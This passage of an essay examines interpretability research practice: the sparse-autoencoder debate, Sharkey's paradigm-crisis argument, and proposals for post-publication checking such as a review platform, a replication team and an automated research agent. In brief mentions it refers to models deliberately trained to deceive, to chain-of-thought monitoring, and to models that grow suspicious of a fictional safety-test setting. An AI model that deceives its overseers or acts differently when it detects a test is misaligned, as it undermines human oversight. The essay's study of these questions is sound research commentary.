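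The team partly agreed. It had already admitted in the post to being less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so losing to linear probes still counts against SAEs.

Marks preferred tasks in which a person uses an understanding of the features. In his example, a classifier has learned to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender and profession always go together. Someone who can recognize the gender features can remove them without labeled data that separates gender from profession. Even here, the simple baseline of deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that the approach would succeed on harder tasks but didn't undermine the argument for it. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up often, since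 people could usually collect the missing data.

Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs on other grounds in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper for ICML 2026. They argue that SAEs may be weak at acting on concepts people already have in mind but are especially good at discovering new ones, and that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. The distinction fits most of the evidence. Someone has to name a property before a probe can be trained to detect it, and the DeepMind team might never have thought to look for question marks. But SAEs also need to be compared with baselines at discovery, and simpler methods had already matched them at finding flaws in datasets.

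Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark replied to AxBench's steering results in *Steering LLMs?*, where they blame the labels that AxBench used. They relabeled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, so a feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" was labeled "baseball". The new labels raised steering scores on several of the forums to the level of LoRA, but prompting still scored higher.

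This shows that some SAE features are good steering tools, but not that an SAE will contain one for whatever concept a user needs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 matches between a feature and a tag, whereas AxBench started from a list of concepts. That may be why choosing features with labeled examples hadn't helped in AxBench. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so some of the concepts may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for every feature, although Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept.

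Garriga-Alonso thinks the loss of interest in SAEs has gone too far. He concedes that they miss about 20% of the variance in activations and did not help his own research. But many of their features make sense, and researchers can add the missing part back as an error term when they trace a circuit, then check whether it matters. He expects better engineering to fix many of these problems.

### Sharkey's argument that a paradigm is in crisis

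Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability already has a paradigm, though researchers often call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed theory or methods yet. He uses the term as the philosopher Thomas Kuhn did, for a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. In Kuhn's account, research within a paradigm turns up anomalies, and when enough of them resist explanation, the field enters a crisis that may end with a new paradigm. Sharkey thinks mechanistic interpretability took its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of neural networks as models of the mind. The ideas it took include that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons and that representations can overlap.

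Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. The first, from about 2012 to 2021, focused on single neurons and ran into trouble because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The second began in 2022 with work on superposition and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By 2025 it had its own anomalies: nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, small dictionaries missed features, features in large dictionaries broke down into further parts, and some features seemed to need more than one dimension. Sharkey considers the DeepMind post the last straw.

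Sharkey's proposed solution is parameter decomposition, which divides a model's weights instead of its activations. The parts have to add up exactly to the original weights, each should be simple, and the model should need only a few of them for any input. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, a researcher should be able to remove it without affecting texts that don't use that fact. Sharkey works on this method and was recruiting people for it, so the argument also promotes his own research. He acknowledges that it doesn't yet work well enough on large models to count as a third wave.

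Several readers objected. Adam Shai found parameter decomposition so similar to the current approach that he could rewrite Sharkey's case for it as a case for decomposing activations. Another reader asked what would happen if the method left one large component that nobody could explain, much like the features an SAE misses. A reader with a background in neuroscience thought some of the parallels were superficial, since scientists in almost every field increase or decrease things to see what happens. Someone else defended "pre-paradigmatic" as a useful word for a field without a good paradigm.

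The sharpest comment came from a reader who asked why Sharkey's history left out research on explainable AI. The reader was not surprised that SAEs failed, and thought that how long it took anyone to point this out should have prompted a discussion about how the community does science. Sharkey conceded to Shai that knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, though not a huge amount, and that whether the field has a paradigm probably makes little difference to what people should do.

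According to Potts, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that a field still working out its goals needs freedom from benchmarks and fixed metrics. Potts shares their worry that benchmarks encourage small improvements to old ideas. But he thinks that without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to justify every assumption. His team built AxBench in a few months on very little money, so he sees no reason why a rich laboratory couldn't explore freely and still publish fair comparisons. Chanin's audit weakens this argument, because a bad benchmark can lead researchers to chase noise. Without any benchmark, though, they would have only impressive demonstrations to judge by.

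### The turn to pragmatic goals

In March 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it would explore other subjects, including what changes inside a model during further training and the inner workings of models deliberately trained to deceive. On December 1, 2025, Nanda and colleagues described a broader change of direction in a forum post, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. In Potts's summary of the post, the original plan to fully reverse-engineer large models had made too little progress towards its near-term goals.

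Potts has mixed feelings about this. He thinks four years is a short trial for a project that might take 40, or even 400, but that pursuing smaller gains makes sense for people whose aim is safety. He regrets that the two DeepMind posts made people around him doubt interpretability altogether. He compares them to carpenters who learn that a jigsaw is only good for cutting curves and conclude that carpentry is useless.

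Marks held something close to the pragmatic view before the team gave it a name. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful. He had always treated SAEs as an elaborate way of grouping activations, so people who expected a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had much more reason to be disappointed than he did.

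The field dropped SAEs faster than it dropped the assumptions behind them. Anthropic moved on to transcoders and related tools, which imitate what part of a model does instead of reconstructing its activations at one point. These tools still describe the model with a small number of active features from a large dictionary. The DeepMind team had been pessimistic about these tools too, but the circuit-tracing results that others have since repeated depend on them. Good results with such tools are some evidence that sparse descriptions are useful, but much weaker evidence that the model itself uses those features.

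### Whether informality caused the concentration

Informal publication probably helped SAEs spread. Anthropic released its two best-known SAE studies on its own website, and a reviewer could have asked it to compare Golden Gate Claude with a model prompted to behave the same way. Forums also helped enthusiasm spread quickly among people who shared mentors and tools.

But conferences did little to restrain the enthusiasm. ICLR accepted the paper by Cunningham's group in 2024 and an OpenAI study of a new SAE design in 2025. ICML published SAEBench in 2025, including two metrics that Chanin, at the same conference a year later, recommended against using. Reviewers judge one paper at a time, so they can accept a sensible paper on SAEs however many other groups are writing one, and nobody reviews how the whole field divides its effort.

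Fields with refereed journals can concentrate on one approach in the same way. Potts, who began in linguistics, compares interpretability to the Minimalist Program, which Noam Chomsky set out in a 1995 book. Linguists have studied it intensively for 30 years, and they joke that it is still only a "program". Prestige, a few busy mentors and expensive shared tools would have had much the same effect on people writing for journals, so they explain the rush to SAEs better than the lack of peer review does.

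Informal channels also carried some of the most important corrections. The DeepMind team thought its results didn't suit a paper, so many of them might have stayed inside the company without a forum. Preprints also made corrections public sooner. Kantamneni and colleagues released their study in February 2025, five months before it appeared at ICML.

Potts makes the more worrying accusation that most criticism of SAEs carried little weight until influential insiders repeated it. If so, only a few people could change what researchers in the field believed, even though anyone could publish. This is hard to test because the outside criticism and the DeepMind post came out within about two months of each other. But the post cites AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues among its reasons, so insiders were paying attention to outside criticism by then. Wu and colleagues had even thanked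 Nanda for advice on how to choose SAE features for their test.

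## Proposals for checking results after publication

Many checks of published findings never make it into a paper. Lan and colleagues point to a LessWrong comment reporting a researcher's retest of the circuit GPT-2 uses to supply the name "Mary". The researcher used causal scrubbing, a strict test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. The model kept only a fraction of its original preference for the right name, so the explanation looked less complete than the original paper's measure had suggested, though the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who learned about the circuit from ARENA or from the conference paper could easily miss this retest.

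### A platform for continuous review

Lan and colleagues want to collect such checks on one website. Anyone could post a replication, a negative result, a criticism or an unfinished experiment, with the code in a repository that others could copy and build on. Commenters could question a single plot or choice of metric without reviewing the whole paper. Users would propose and debate guidelines for good experiments on separate pages, citing results from the site. A third tool, the claim graph, would link each claim to the results and assumptions it depends on. The group calls this continuous reviewing and wants it to complement peer review.

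Lindsey's claim that a model can sometimes notice and name an injected concept would suit such a site, because the evidence on it is spread across preprints and forum posts. On the claim's page, users would first list the assumptions it depends on. One is that the model answers "yes" because it has detected something, not because the injection makes it agree with any question. Another is that the model works out the concept from its internal state, rather than the injection pushing the word into its answer.

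Users would then attach the checks. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* would count against extending the claim to every large model. The replication also tested a finer range of injection strengths around the point where Llama's behavior changed, still without success, which makes it less likely that the first attempt had just missed the right setting. *Introspection or confusion?*, by a newcomer to the field, reports that the effect was easy to reproduce in small models but came from noise or "confusion" caused by the injection. That post would go under the first assumption, where other users could mark the link as weak or strong.

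If users came to doubt that assumption, software would lower the claim's score and alert everyone following the claim. The later controls by Lederman and Mahowald, which left some evidence of detection, could raise the score again. Someone might also propose a guideline that every such experiment include unrelated questions whose right answer is "no". A reader would find the failed attempt, the rival explanation and the better controls in one place, though none of this would settle whether Claude can introspect.

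Lan and colleagues also describe an imaginary audit to show how a guideline would work. In it, researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that recognize a possible heart attack in a patient's description. The auditors check the prompts, rerun the activation patching on new examples and get similar results. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent".

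That measure can mislead. Suppose a model gives 10% to "urgent", 10% to "non-urgent" and 80% to other words. If patching raises the first two to 20% each, the probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the model still doesn't prefer it to "non-urgent". When the auditors compare the two labels directly, several supposedly important parts have almost no effect or the opposite effect, so the auditors reject the study's central claim. The example supports checking the metric as well as the code. But the group invented both the study and its flaw, so the example doesn't show how often real audits would find such mistakes.

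The platform would have helped only partly with the dispute over the card-shuffling network. It could have warned readers of the first explanation as soon as the second appeared, but reconciling the two took new mathematics and new experiments. A claim graph might also have shown how many papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) relied on the assumption that sparsity recovers a model's own features. But users would first have had to write that assumption down, and people seldom write down assumptions that nobody around them questions. Lan and colleagues accept that no claim graph would be complete.

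### Objections to the platform

The most obvious danger is that guidelines will discourage unusual research. Lan and colleagues reply that theirs would set only minimum requirements, each of which would need supporting evidence, and that users could remove any that proved arbitrary. They agree that a young field should begin without much structure, but think interpretability researchers now have enough experience to start drafting standards. They answer the worry that methods change too fast by saying that general techniques such as activation patching and steering will last.

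This is reasonable for basic advice, such as testing a method on a random network. It is riskier for specific metrics, since a guideline written in 2025 could well have required the two SAEBench metrics that Chanin later advised against. An editable guideline can be updated quickly, but only if someone maintains it.

Incentives are a bigger problem. Lan and colleagues concede that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige and takes time from writing new ones. They suggest public profiles listing a person's reviews, negative results and corrections, much as a programmer's GitHub page lists code. Reviewers could build a reputation in one area, as people do on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. But a profile helps someone's career only if employers and grant-makers read it, and the group offers no evidence that they would.

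The platform also had no users when Lan and colleagues proposed it, as they acknowledge. They planned to test interest through surveys and workshops, and they see the lively discussions on LessWrong as a sign that people will take part. They also mention ARBOR, a Bau Lab project in which people post questions about reasoning models, find collaborators and share partial results.

The public table of Nanda's open problems is a less encouraging precedent. Contributing to it took very little effort, yet it went out of date and missed some finished work. A claim graph would require much more work from its users, and people who discuss new posts won't necessarily maintain records of old ones.

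A busy platform would have to decide whose judgment counts. Lan and colleagues propose letting readers switch between a view open to everyone, one limited to verified people and one limited to verified experts. They also suggest that a language model could check whether a voter had given a logical reason. Anonymous accounts might help junior researchers criticize famous laboratories. An expert-only view could have the opposite effect if Potts is right that outside criticism of SAEs carried little weight.

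### A team that repeats experiments

Second Look Research addresses the incentive problem more simply, by paying people to check results. It began with the founder's complaint on LessWrong that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate. The founder wrote that one of them, with a score of more than 100 on the site, was mostly false and looked good only when evaluated in a very specific way. The founder estimated that a junior researcher could judge a paper in 10 to 25 hours, so a small team costing about $200,000 a year could cover most of the important ones.

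The complaint named no papers, and one reader called it "indistinguishable from noise". The founder answered that it would be in bad taste to name a paper without a detailed explanation, which would take about ten more hours. Another reader warned against confusing false results with fragile ones that depend on details the authors never wrote down, and asked whether the founder had contacted the authors, which the founder had not done. A group that had tried to build on a different paper said that its own check had taken far longer than 25 hours. Even so, one reader said they would probably give at least $100,000 to a competent team, and another said they would probably give at least $50,000.

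A reader commenting on *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* also asked for an example, from the last five years, of a case where an early replication would have saved other people's effort. The founder offered an older Redwood Research paper on adversarial training, whose authors had already admitted that parts of their account were misleading. That example shows that a flawed account can get published, but not that the flaw wasted anyone's time. The founder argued more convincingly that successful replications are useful too, because researchers can't currently assume that a result will hold.

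The team uses five criteria to choose papers:

- how much the paper shapes discussion, policy or the practices of leading AI companies
- how much other important research depends on it
- how likely it seems to fail when someone repeats it or tries it elsewhere
- how much time and money the replication would take
- how recent it is, ideally so that the replication appears within a few weeks

These priorities are sensible for a small team, but its results can't be used to estimate how much of the field is unreliable, because a team that looks for vulnerable papers should find more failures than one that chooses at random. The founder was aware of the danger of hunting for bad papers and was considering a public vote on which papers to replicate, though a vote would probably favor famous work.

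Under its rules, the team first writes new code from the paper's text, following the described method exactly, and checks whether it gets the same results. It then looks for other problems, such as a missing baseline, a claim that fails a statistical test, or a limitation that is obvious in the code but absent from the paper. If the results don't match, the team asks the original researchers for help. If nobody can explain the difference, it reports what it tried and says that the reason is unknown. If the researchers still disagree with the team, it attaches their comment to its report.

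Writing new code can expose bugs like the one behind Anthropic's faulty diagram, even when the original files are missing. New code would not have resolved the card-network dispute, which was about how to explain the networks. Searching for missing baselines would have been more useful for the early SAE demonstrations.

### What the 2026 fellowship found

Second Look Research had posted three replications and announced two more by the time it summarized its first summer fellowship. Only one of the three concerned interpretability. Another, Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, studied models' written reasoning and found that a result Google researchers had reported for Gemini held across 11 models from six families.

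The interpretability study, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, repeated another of Lindsey's experiments. Lindsey had told Claude to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word, and measured how closely the model's activations matched a direction for that word. The fellowship team tried this on 14 public models, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. In every one, the match was stronger when the model was told to think about the word. Lindsey had compared the match with zero, but the team used a more demanding baseline, the range of matches it found for unrelated words.

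The replication supports Lindsey's observation but favors a modest explanation. A model with 270 million parameters is very unlikely to monitor its own thoughts, and the effect showed no clear trend with size. The team suspects that the instruction just marks the word as important, so that attention heads draw on it more, a possibility Lindsey had also raised. The team did not trace the attention heads involved, so this remains a guess.

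Replications can easily go wrong over technical details. Google's Gemma models have a few extremely large activation values, which made the team's first measurements so noisy that less careful researchers might have reported that the finding failed on Gemma. The team got clear results only after subtracting an average from the activations, a step the other models didn't need.

Second Look Research now wants to rerun its replications whenever a company releases a new model. It expects this to cost between $0 and $5,000 per paper and planned to start with one part-time undergraduate. Once the code works, adding a model may take a single command, but the fellows found that writing up the results could take longer than the engineering. A reader objected that new models may have trained on the paper being replicated, and that some already respond with suspicion to the fictional setting of one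 well-known safety experiment. The team replied that it could build private versions of the most important tests. Experiments on activations will still be limited to public models.

### Automated checking

AI agents could greatly reduce the effort needed to replicate results. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes a hypothesis, a second designs and runs the experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides what to revise. The agents can use a library of 32 methods, including activation patching and other interventions.

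To test Mechanist, the researchers gave it only one claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers. It could not see the papers or their code, so it had to design its own experiments. Three human experts rated its work at 87% for use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for carrying out the experiments and 87% for analyzing the results. Claude Code, given the same claims, scored roughly 9% to 13% lower. Mechanist did worst on safety topics, where it averaged 67%.

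These scores measure how well the system did the work, not whether the 16 claims were true. Under one criterion, the system got credit for reaching the same interpretation as the original paper or for plausibly explaining any difference. That is fair if the papers are right, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether the system would catch a false claim. Hiding the paper keeps the system from copying the original mistakes, but if the system gets a different answer, the cause may be its own choice of experiment. The fellows follow the text exactly, which makes a failure easier to interpret.

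Two AI judges also ranked Mechanist first, though by smaller margins. Wang, Fang and colleagues suggest that the human experts were better at noticing subtle errors in method. If so, a system that relies on AI to approve its own experiments will miss some of the most important mistakes.

The same system also produces new research that somebody has to check. In a test of how varied its ideas were, it generated 140 hypotheses in each of four fields, almost as many per field as the total submissions to the 2024 ICML workshop. In one case study it produced a "mechanism theory of belief", based on attention heads in small public models. Disabling one head cut a model's accuracy at reporting what a person believes from 86% to 34%, while disabling random heads had little effect. This is decent evidence that the head matters for such questions, but the card-network dispute showed that this kind of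 test reveals little about what a part computes.

Workshop chairs were already struggling with AI-written submissions in 2026. Agents will help only if they reduce the work of checking papers faster than they reduce the work of producing them, and so far a convincing draft is much easier to produce than a convincing audit. Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and the standards for success, even though the system can run without them. Lan and colleagues would also have agents trace long chains of claims and run code, but leave the final judgment to humans.

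### Shared benchmarks

A benchmark tests a method before people rely on it for many separate findings. MIB gives researchers the same tasks and data for finding the circuit behind a behavior and for finding where a model stores a particular variable. It keeps some test data private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers. According to Lan and colleagues, InterpBench supplies 86 partly artificial transformers whose circuits are known, so a researcher can check whether a method finds the right mechanism or only a plausible one.

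Testing methods on models with known circuits can expose wrong explanations that replication can miss, since two teams can make the same mistake. These tests are less informative about large language models, whose mechanisms may be messier than any circuit a researcher would build. Benchmarks also evaluate methods in general, so a good score for activation patching is weak evidence that a particular paper used it well. SAEBench showed that benchmarks themselves need checking.

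### Which proposals keep publication fast

The platform, the replication team and the automated systems would all check results after publication, so none of them would delay a forum post or laboratory article. Benchmarks add some work before publication, but mainly for people who introduce a new method. Readers would instead wait after publication to learn whether a result holds. More than a year passed between the first explanation of the card network and the study that reconciled it with the rival explanation. A replication within a few weeks would be a great improvement, though it would probably catch coding errors and missing baselines more often than wrong explanations.

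Formal venues are slower but give people a better reason to check results. BlackboxNLP's 2026 track for repeating established results lets researchers publish replications as refereed papers, which employers already recognize. Machine learning also has archives for reproductions and a journal for negative results, but Lan and colleagues think these outlets do too little to keep people discussing and rechecking the work. Peer review doesn't have to delay the release of a replication if the venue lets researchers post a preprint first.
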